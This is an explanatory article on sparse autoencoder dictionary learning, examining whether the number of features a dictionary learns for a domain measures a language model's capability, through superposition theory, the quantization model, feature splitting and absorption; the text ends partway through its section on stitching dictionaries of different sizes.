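# Does the number of learned features for a domain predict capability in it?

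## What it means to count a model's features for a domain

Dictionary learning is a method for breaking the internal activity of a neural network into parts that people can interpret. On a language model, it produces features, each of which tends to switch on for one kind of text, such as bugs in computer code or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activity of the first. The resulting dictionary may hold thousands or millions of features, which researchers can sort by subject to count how many relate to chemistry, Portuguese or chess.

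Some developers come close to treating that number as a measure of skill. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team released dictionaries for seven of its models, describes each active feature as a "micro-capability" and uses the set of features that a benchmark activates as a proxy for the capabilities it tests. Whether this proxy is valid depends first on what a feature count measures.

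### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, this vector has 2,048 numbers. Individual units, such as neurons, rarely have one clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

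Directions in the space of activations often do better. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a reason to expect this. Most of a network's computation is linear, so a later layer can pick out a property in a single step if the property lies along a direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises the idea. In the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give it, the activation vector for an input $x$ is approximately a sum

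$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ measures how far property $j$ is present (the text is in French, the text mentions a dog) and $w_j$ is that property's direction.

A network can represent more properties than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another (2,048 for Qwen3-1.7B), but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, and a network can use those too. These directions overlap slightly, which causes interference, where one active property looks like faint traces of others.

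Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two properties, each present independently with probability $p$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder treats a positive $h$ as the first property and a negative $h$ as the second. It fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. If each property appears in one input in a hundred, the decoder fails on one input in ten thousand and recovers about 99% of each property's variance. Sharing works here because the properties are rare. Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect in tiny networks trained to store five properties in two dimensions. The networks kept only two of the five when the properties were common, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

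So the number of properties a layer holds can't be determined from its size and has to be estimated. It is not clear that there is a true number to estimate. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and did not firmly commit to any, and Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. The literature also uses the word in two ways. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, distinguish the unknown "network features", which they suppose the model uses, from the "dictionary features" that an SAE learns, and hope that the two match. Only dictionary features can be counted, so from here on "feature" without a qualifier means a dictionary feature.

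### How a sparse autoencoder makes features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, and their equations are typical. Let $x$ be the activation vector for one token. The encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

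ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature can be fully off. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features' directions $W^{dec}_i$, each weighted by its activity:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the biases $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{dec}_i\rVert\right].$$

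The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and so trains the SAE to rebuild each vector from few features. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss doesn't measure what the language model does with the vector or whether the model's answers are right.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a variant called TopK. It keeps the $k$ largest activities for each token and sets the rest to zero,

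$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\right),$$

so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. With the ReLU version the trainer tunes $\lambda$ and sees how sparse the result is. With TopK the trainer picks the number outright.

Several quantities describe the finished dictionary. Its *width*, $F$, is the total number of features, which the person training it chooses in advance. Bricken and colleagues decomposed one layer of 512 neurons into as few as 512 features and as many as 131,072. *L0* is the average number of features active on a token. It was below 300 in all three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, which had widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million. *Feature density*, $d_i$, is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active. The densities add up to L0, so their average is L0 divided by $F$. Doubling the width while holding L0 fixed therefore halves the average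 density, whatever the language model can do.

A *live* feature activates at least once over a large sample of text, and a *dead* one never does. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens and found about 2% of features dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the "34 million" dictionary had about 12 million live features. Gao and colleagues used the same cutoff and a training recipe designed to prevent dead features, and had only 7% dead at a width of 16 million. The cutoff is a convention, and *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses 5 million inputs instead. The number of live features also depends on the type of SAE. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports tests of two dictionaries on a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with the same width (65,536) and nearly the same L0 (about 20).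 About 59,000 features (90%) were live in the TopK dictionary, compared with about 14,000 (22%) in the JumpReLU dictionary, which zeroes activities below a learned threshold.

### From a dictionary to a count

To get a domain feature count, an analyst picks a layer, trains or downloads a dictionary for it, drops the dead features, scores each of the others for its connection with the domain, and counts those that score above a threshold. In symbols:

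$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \mathbf{1}\left[d_i(T) > 0\right]\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[s_i(D) > \tau\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. $T$ is the text sample that separates live features from dead ones, $D$ is the text that stands for the domain, $s_i$ is the score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The analyst chooses $F$, $T$, $D$, $s$ and $\tau$. The layer, the sparsity setting and the dictionary's training text are also choices, which do not appear in the formula but affect the features available to count. Someone who uses public dictionaries instead of training one still has to choose among them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models that come in two widths, 16,000 and 262,000, at three levels of L0, so there are six candidate dictionaries for one model.

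There are three kinds of score. The most common is an *activation contrast*, which compares how a feature behaves on text from the domain and on other text. To find features for toxic language, the Qwen team scored each feature by the share of toxic examples in which it fires at least once, minus the share of clean examples in which it does. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses other versions as baselines. These rank features by the difference in mean activation, by mean and frequency together, or by the mutual information between a feature's activity and the model's behaviour. Many of these methods keep the $K$ highest-ranked features. This is useful for finding a few good features, but it can't show how many features the model has for the domain, because the analyst chooses $K$ beforehand.

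The Qwen team's benchmark measure drops the contrast altogether. A feature belongs to a benchmark if it is active on the last token of any question:

$$F(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)$$

By this rule, 63% of the features for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, are also features for MATH, a set of competition problems, while only 10% of MATH's features are also features for GSM8K. MATH therefore has about six times as many. Part of that gap may reflect MATH's wider range of mathematics. But a benchmark's feature set can only grow as questions are added, and both counts come from the same model and dictionary, so the ratio primarily reflects differences between the two question sets rather than differences in skill.

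An analyst can also count features by *machine-written label*, for example by searching the labels for "chemistry" and counting the hits. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. The labels vary a good deal in quality. One of Cunningham and colleagues' sample features is labeled "legal terms and court case references" and scores only 0.19, but a keyword search would still count it as a law feature. *Follow the Features* (2026) found no recorded activations in a public database for three of the four features that mattered most to its method. Two of those three had labels with nothing to support them, and the third had no label. Using human judges does not remove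 the difficulty, because they still have to decide how specific a description must be. When Templeton and colleagues searched for a feature for the physicist Richard Feynman, the description "mid-20th century physicists" did not qualify, but the same description with "especially Richard Feynman" added just barely did.

The remaining kind of score measures a feature's *effect on output* by changing the feature's value, running the rest of the model and checking whether the answer changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied such a rule to the task of naming the country a city is in. They searched for the smallest set of features whose values, copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, make the model answer "Japan". For three dictionaries of one layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,000 features, the sets contained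 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 features. When they required each feature to be active in at least eight of the test contexts, the sets shrank to 7,715, 1,167 and 1,750.

Scores based on activation and scores based on effect pick out different features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. They picked this example after the fact, but they also prove a general result. Data from ordinary prompts show how the output responds only along the directions in which activations naturally vary, and an intervention can push activations in other directions, where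 those data don't constrain the response. A count based on activation contrast can therefore support a claim about which text a feature goes with, but a claim that the model uses the feature needs an intervention.

With some thresholds, a high count can mean that the features capture a concept badly. *ESSI* (2026), a search method for features of image models, counts the fewest features a simple classifier needs for each concept to reach 95% of the accuracy it would have with the whole dictionary, up to a limit of 64. A concept that one feature captures perfectly therefore gets a count of 1, while a concept that the dictionary captures badly may get 64.

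### Three comparisons

People who cite feature counts may have any of three questions in mind.

- Does a model perform better in the domains for which it has more features? Here the model and the dictionary stay fixed and the domain varies.
- Does a model with more features for chemistry beat another model at chemistry? Here the domain stays fixed and the model varies.
- Does a larger dictionary of one model reveal more capability in it? Here only the dictionary varies.

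Only the comparisons between domains and between models are about capability, meaning a model's measured performance on tasks. Training a wider SAE can raise the feature count, but it doesn't change the language model's weights or answers, so the increase can't reflect a gain in capability. The wider SAE may find features in the network that a narrower one missed, or it may divide one feature into several (*feature splitting*).

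The choice of dictionary also affects comparisons between models. Two models have different activation spaces, so each needs its own dictionary, and researchers choose its width. For dense (non-mixture) models, Qwen-Scope sets the width at 16 times the length of the activation vector, which gives about 32,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B and 64,000 for Qwen3-8B. Almost none of these features are dead, so the larger model has about twice as many live features by construction. If chemistry took up the same share of both dictionaries, the larger model would also have twice as many chemistry features. It is probably better at chemistry too, so feature count and capability would rise together even though the difference in count came from the choice of width.

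### Two meanings of "downstream performance"

Papers on SAEs often report that larger dictionaries improve "downstream" results, but these results usually measure the quality of the dictionary, not the language model's capability. Gao and colleagues' *downstream loss* measures how much worse the language model predicts text when a layer's activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. With their 16-million-feature dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This figure measures how much the reconstruction loses; GPT-4 itself was no weaker than before. Their *probe loss* measures how well the best single feature sorts text on 61 yes-or-no questions, such as its sentiment or its language. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) likewise reports test accuracy on 113 classification tasks using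 the best one or five features. Those accuracies are for small classifiers that take the dictionary's features as input, so they can rise from one SAE to the next while the language model's benchmark scores stay the same.

A model can also have a feature for something without being able to do it. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, security holes in code and biological weapons, and they warned readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features". They pointed out that knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying, and that both differ from lying in practice. They were concerned with safety, but the distinction applies equally to ordinary skills. For example, a model could have hundreds of features that fire on newspaper reports of chess championships and still play illegal moves. Those features would be live, and both an activation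 contrast and a label would assign them to chess.

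## What theories of learning predict about feature counts and skill

There is a good theoretical reason to expect some kind of count to track capability. If a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, and better models have learned more of them, then the number of pieces a model has learned measures its capability. The hard part is showing that dictionary features are those pieces.

### The quantization model

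*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea to explain scaling laws. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as a power law when the model grows or trains on more data. The paper proposes that networks learn *quanta*, indivisible modules that each retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or provide some other basic skill. In this account, a model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most-used quanta first.

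The third assumption is about frequencies. Rank the quanta by use, and suppose the $k$-th one helps with a share of predictions

$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Suppose also that the loss on a prediction is $b$ before the model has learned the quantum it needs, and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has average loss

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

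where $c$ is a constant. The last step replaces the sum with an integral: the area under $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ beyond $n$ is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. So a power law in how often skills are useful becomes a power law in loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters $C$, a model with $P$ parameters learns about $P/C$ of them, and doubling the model's size doubles the count.

The theory therefore predicts that capability rises with the number of quanta, but much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models. With that exponent, doubling the number of quanta removes about 6% of the reducible loss, and halving the loss takes roughly 4,000 times as many quanta.

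The prediction also applies better to comparisons between models than between domains. A model performs worse the more often it needs quanta it lacks, and counting the quanta it has doesn't measure this. Suppose one domain needs 50 quanta and the model has all of them, while another needs 5,000 and the model has 500. The model has ten times as many quanta for the second domain but performs worse in it.

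The mechanism works on data built to fit the theory. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contain an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent, and each subtask switched from unsolved to solved at a particular network size. The average loss over all 500 still fell smoothly as network size increased.

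In real language, though, loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which could mean that many quanta contribute to each prediction, or that learning isn't discrete at all. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" calls discreteness probably its riskiest assumption. It also describes an experiment that clustered 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model by the weight changes each would produce in training. Many clusters looked like skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence, and cluster sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, against an expected −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But the clustering algorithm needed the number of clusters as an input, so the experiment did not count the model's quanta.

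The 2023 theory treats quanta as independent, but Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) show in *On the creation of narrow AI* that learning one task can depend on training on others. They trained networks on four simple tasks together with a task that combines all four, and 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task. When they trained only on the combined task, none of 40 learned it within two billion examples. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

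Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the theory so that learning one quantum can depend on having learned others. The time a network takes to acquire quantum $q$ is proportional to $\kappa_q/p_q$, where $p_q$ is the share of examples that require it and $\kappa_q$ is the difficulty of building it from what the network already has. They tried to recover quanta from the training history of a small transformer (the standard language-model architecture) that turns numerals into English number names. Their chosen cutoff gave 13 candidates, and a finer breakdown gave 22, so a count of quanta also depends on a threshold. They have not applied the method to a large language model, so nobody can yet check the count against one.

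### Why the argument does not transfer to dictionary features

Quanta and dictionary features need not match one to one, because a quantum is a computation and a dictionary feature is a direction in one layer's activations. To add 2,534 and 7,261, for example, a model has to represent the digits, line them up and add each pair. An SAE may pick up some of the intermediate values as dozens of features, but a dictionary for a single layer doesn't capture the operations that turn one value into the next, because those take place between layers. Even in the number-naming study, the working model that Minniti and colleagues built from 13 quanta has 39 units that each write a vector into the activations.

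Computing a set of answers can also require more width than storing them in a layer. Shi and colleagues describe a result that shows this for networks of fixed depth that must compute every task in certain families of sparse logical tasks. The number of features that fit in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks the network can compute.

Some features may not contribute to any skill. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation vector, including any part that later layers ignore. If the activations contain information about a web page's formatting, the SAE can learn a feature for that formatting whether or not the model uses it.

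The remaining difference is that the network's parameters limit the count in the quantization model, whereas the width the researcher chose limits it in a dictionary.

### How training allocates a dictionary's features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out what follows from that limit. They adapt a model by Ari Brill of how networks divide their capacity among parts of the data. Suppose the network has features of its own, and that network feature $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of the data. An SAE of width $F$ devotes $n_i$ dictionary features to it, which leaves an error (including the sparsity penalty) of $L_i(n_i)$. Training then amounts to minimising

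$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = F.$$

Each dictionary feature goes where it reduces the total most. The derivation assumes that each dictionary feature serves a single network feature and that different network features occupy subspaces at right angles to each other. The paper acknowledges that this is not true of real networks.

In the simplest case, every network feature is either on or off. One dictionary feature fully captures a network feature and a second adds nothing, so the best dictionary of $F$ features covers the $F$ most common network features. The number of distinct network features it finds, $D(F)$, is therefore $F$. With power-law frequencies, the SAE's loss falls as $F^{-\alpha}$. The algebra is the same as in the quantization model, except that here the dictionary grows. This result fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that wider dictionaries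 pick up rarer concepts. It also means that a domain's count depends on how many of its features are common enough in the dictionary's training text to be included, even if the model has learned the whole domain.

Some network features are curves or surfaces, called *feature manifolds*, rather than single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the days of the week lie in order around a loop. A circle fits in two dimensions, but when Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle, the larger SAEs divided it into shorter arcs, with features covering each arc. The loss kept falling slightly as they added features, up to several dozen.

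To see where this leads, suppose that the loss on every network feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, so that a small $\beta$ means extra features keep helping for a long time. At the optimum, moving a dictionary feature from one network feature to another gains nothing, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

The result depends on which exponent is larger:

- If $\alpha < \beta$, common manifolds fill up quickly. $D(F)$ grows in proportion to $F$, so a wider dictionary keeps finding new network features at a steady rate.
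- If $\beta < \alpha$, common manifolds go on absorbing features. $D(F)$ grows only as $F^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the ratio of discoveries to dictionary features shrinks towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many network features.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's features. In one simulation, the most common network feature was a manifold and the rest were simple on/off features. With $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million network features, which leaves about 97 million for the manifold. If that manifold represented dates, counting features by domain would make the model look extremely knowledgeable about dates.

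### Are real dictionaries in that regime?

The paper leaves this question open, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. Its attempt to estimate $\alpha$ from public dictionaries for Google's Gemma models doesn't help much. Firing frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which the paper reads as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in the paper's own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model rules out. A second estimate, which the paper calls highly speculative, treats features as quanta and borrows $\alpha$ from language models' scaling laws. That gives 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the scaling law.

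To estimate $\beta$, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, extra features kept helping up to at least 10,000, with $\beta$ around 0.05. That is below either borrowed value of $\alpha$, so it would put real dictionaries in the bad regime. However, in real networks a feature's intensity also varies, which puts points at different distances from the centre. When they added this variation, extra features stopped helping at about two per dimension, one for each sign. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against the bad regime.

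They also looked for the crowding that heavy tiling should cause. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, few features pointed in nearly the same direction as their nearest neighbour. In one of these dictionaries, the closest pairs each included a dead feature. The image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, though some may be duplicates.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, provide more direct evidence from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE on one layer and measured how many features it took to rebuild known manifolds, such as years, colours and temperatures. It took far more features than the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. In the years manifold, some features fired every ten years, following the last digit, while others tracked the decade. So real dictionaries do contain surplus, partly redundant features for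 manifolds, and a raw count will include them. But they tested only two widths, 8 and 16 times the length of the activation vector, and did not measure how discovery grows with width. Moderate redundancy now looks well supported, while the runaway regime is still a theoretical possibility.

### Better models with the same number of features

In some theories of superposition, a model improves without gaining any features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks to compress many features into an activation vector of length $m$ and then recover them. When superposition is weak, the network keeps the most frequent features and drops the others. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, much as in the quantization model.

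When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from overlap between their directions. For $\nu$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)} \approx \frac{1}{m} \quad \text{when } \nu \gg m.$$

Doubling $m$ therefore halves the interference and roughly halves the loss without changing the number of features, so even an exact feature count would not show the improvement.

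Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in this second regime. Across four open model families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, loss fell towards a floor as $m^{-0.91}$, close to the predicted $m^{-1}$. This is suggestive, but they treated vocabulary tokens as the features, and tokens are far simpler than the concepts that a domain count is about. Michaud and colleagues had also fitted a different power law to the loss of one of the four families, Pythia, and explained it differently, so a loss curve alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism that produced it.

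Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, connect the two regimes. In the same kind of toy network, with $n$ features of which $E$ are active on average, they find a critical vector length

$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}.$$

A larger network represents more features until it reaches the critical width, after which it represents all of them and the loss falls as $1/m$. When some features are rarer than others, the rare ones are the last to be represented as networks grow. This suggests that a feature count might track capability for rare subjects in small models but not for common subjects in large ones. The result comes from a toy model, but Guo, Liu and Gore point to a similar pattern that Sarkar and Deka found in 2026 when they trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width that scales in the same way, the narrow models' loss stopped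 falling at a floor because they had discarded features.

The idea that skills arrive one at a time may also fail under superposition. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that toy networks without superposition learned features in order of frequency, while networks with it learned them in parallel. If features improve together, the number of learned features does not rise one by one. In one setting, theory predicted that loss would fall as $t^{-0.09}$ over training time $t$ without superposition; with superposition, it fell at close to $t^{-1}$.

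### What would confirm each theory

The key evidence for the quantization model would be a count of quanta that comes from the data, not from the analyst's choices, and that grows in proportion to model size. As each new quantum appears, loss should drop on the predictions that rely on it, and removing the quantum should undo that drop and change little else. Dictionary features could supply such a count only if the count stopped changing as the dictionary grew wider, and if features that together cover one manifold were counted once.

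The capacity-allocation model needs to be tested on a single language model, using dictionaries of many widths. A researcher would group the features that share a manifold, then plot the number of groups against dictionary width on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would indicate that wider dictionaries keep finding new groups at a steady rate, while a slope that stays below 1 would indicate that manifolds are absorbing the extra features. This test would not measure the language model's capability in any domain.

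Testing superposition theories requires comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text. If the smaller model is below the critical length, it should lack some rare features that the larger one has, and do worse where those features matter. If both are above it, they should have the same features, but the larger model's features should overlap less and its loss should be lower.

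## How the count changes when only the dictionary size changes

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features, so the total count rose about elevenfold from the smallest to the largest while the language model stayed the same.

### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues checked how completely each dictionary covered a subject by searching for features for individual members of a family of concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude explain each feature. A person then judged whether any explanation identified that concept specifically.

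Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Someone who judged the model's knowledge of London by the feature count would therefore underestimate it.

Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it came up in text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each frequency by searching text resembling the dictionary's training data for the name with a space on either side, which overcounts a few words, such as "lead". Frequently mentioned elements almost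 always had features, and rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency cutoff was similar in all four categories.

The cutoff followed a simple rule. Let $F$ be the number of live features and $p$ the share of tokens that mention a concept. The concept was more likely than not to have a feature if

$$p \gtrsim \frac{1}{F},$$

and the measured cutoff was consistently slightly below $1/F$. For the three dictionaries, that means about one mention per 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They inferred that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

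This frequency effect could come from the dictionaries' training data or from Sonnet's. The study can't separate the two influences because the training texts were very similar, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. A dictionary can also represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City.

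### A worked example

Suppose a model has learned every concept in two domains. Domain A has 1,000 concepts, each with a frequency of $10^{-5}$ (one mention per 100,000 tokens). Domain B has 10,000 concepts, each with a frequency of $10^{-7}$. If each concept above the cutoff gets exactly one feature, the counts are roughly as follows.

| Live features | Cutoff frequency | Features for A | Features for B |
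|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 million | $10^{-7}$ | 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| 100 million | $10^{-8}$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In the middle row, B's concepts are at the cutoff, so about half of them get features. Judged by feature counts, the same model would appear to have no knowledge of B with the smallest dictionary and ten times as much knowledge of B as of A with the largest.

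In reality, concepts within a domain differ in frequency. A common pattern is Zipf's law, in which the concept of rank $r$ has frequency $c/r$, where $c$ is the frequency of the most common one. (Templeton and colleagues speculate that this law may be connected to their cutoff.) A concept then gets a feature if $c/r > 1/F$, which is the same as $r < cF$. If the model knows $R$ concepts in the domain, the count is

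$$N(F) \approx \min(cF,\; R).$$

With $c = 10^{-4}$, a dictionary with 1 million live features has about 100 for the domain, and one with 10 million has about 1,000. Until the dictionary covers all $R$ concepts the model knows, the count depends only on the dictionary's size and how often the domain appears in its training text, not on $R$. Comparing two domains before then only shows which one appears more often in that text.

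The same problem can hide a real difference between models. Suppose one model represents 1,000 concepts in this domain and another represents 10,000. With 1 million live features per dictionary, both models have a count of 100, and with 10 million, both have a count of 1,000. The counts differ only with larger dictionaries. So a domain's count could measure how many of its concepts the model represents if the dictionary were large enough to capture them all, at which point the count would stop rising as the dictionary grew.

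This calculation is simplified. The actual cutoff is gradual, so some concepts below it have features and some above it do not. The rule comes from one layer of one model, dictionaries trained in one way, and concepts with one-word names, and it may not hold for skills such as balancing a chemical equation. The most serious simplification is that each concept gets only one feature. A concept can acquire several as the dictionary grows, so the count may keep rising after every concept has a feature.

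### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, one feature can be replaced by several more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023 as *feature splitting*. In one of their examples, a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, was replaced by separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The model was the same each time, so the increase does not show that its knowledge of San Francisco grew. The capacity-allocation model predicts splitting when extra features go to concepts that the dictionary already covers.

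But some of the additional features were not splits. The two larger dictionaries had a group of features for earthquakes, and the researchers found nothing related among the nearest features in the smallest dictionary.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *A is for Absorption* that splitting doesn't necessarily make a dictionary harder to interpret. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to identify, and an analyst who knows about them can group them. To detect such cases, they trained a classifier on the best $k$ features for a letter and then added one more. They counted a split if this raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose by looking at examples.

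They also identified a more troublesome effect, *feature absorption*. An SAE could represent the word "short" with two active features, one for the word and one for "starts with S". But its output is sparser, and the reconstruction just as good, if the feature for "short" includes the "starts with S" direction and the general feature stays off. The general feature then fires on most words that start with S but not on "short".

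Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from four properties, one present in 25% of examples and the other three in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four features on this data. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rare properties occur only with the common one. The common property's feature stopped firing whenever that rare property was present, and the rare property's feature pointed in a direction that combined those of both properties. They also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss when properties form such a hierarchy.

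The "short" example comes from a real dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features. The general "starts with S" feature did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. The feature for "short" was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed along the "starts with S" direction. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a feature that appears to represent only one word.

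Absorption makes a domain count depend more on the counting rule. A keyword search for spelling features would include the "starts with S" feature and leave out the one for "short". A score based on effects could include "short" and every other word feature that has absorbed a first letter, possibly thousands of them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature dominates.

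### New information or finer divisions?

A larger count is easier to assess if we know how many of the extra features carry new information and how many divide up what a smaller dictionary already represented. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, by adding features from a 1,536-feature dictionary one at a time to a 768-feature dictionary. If the reconstruction error fell, the added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the combined dictionary was probably representing the same thing twice.

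The outcome depended largely on how similar the feature's direction was to its nearest match in the smaller dictionary. The researchers measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They called features with a similarity of 0.7 or less "novel" and the rest "reconstruction features". Of the 1,536 features, 657 (43%) were novel. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of 0.35, fired on words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%.

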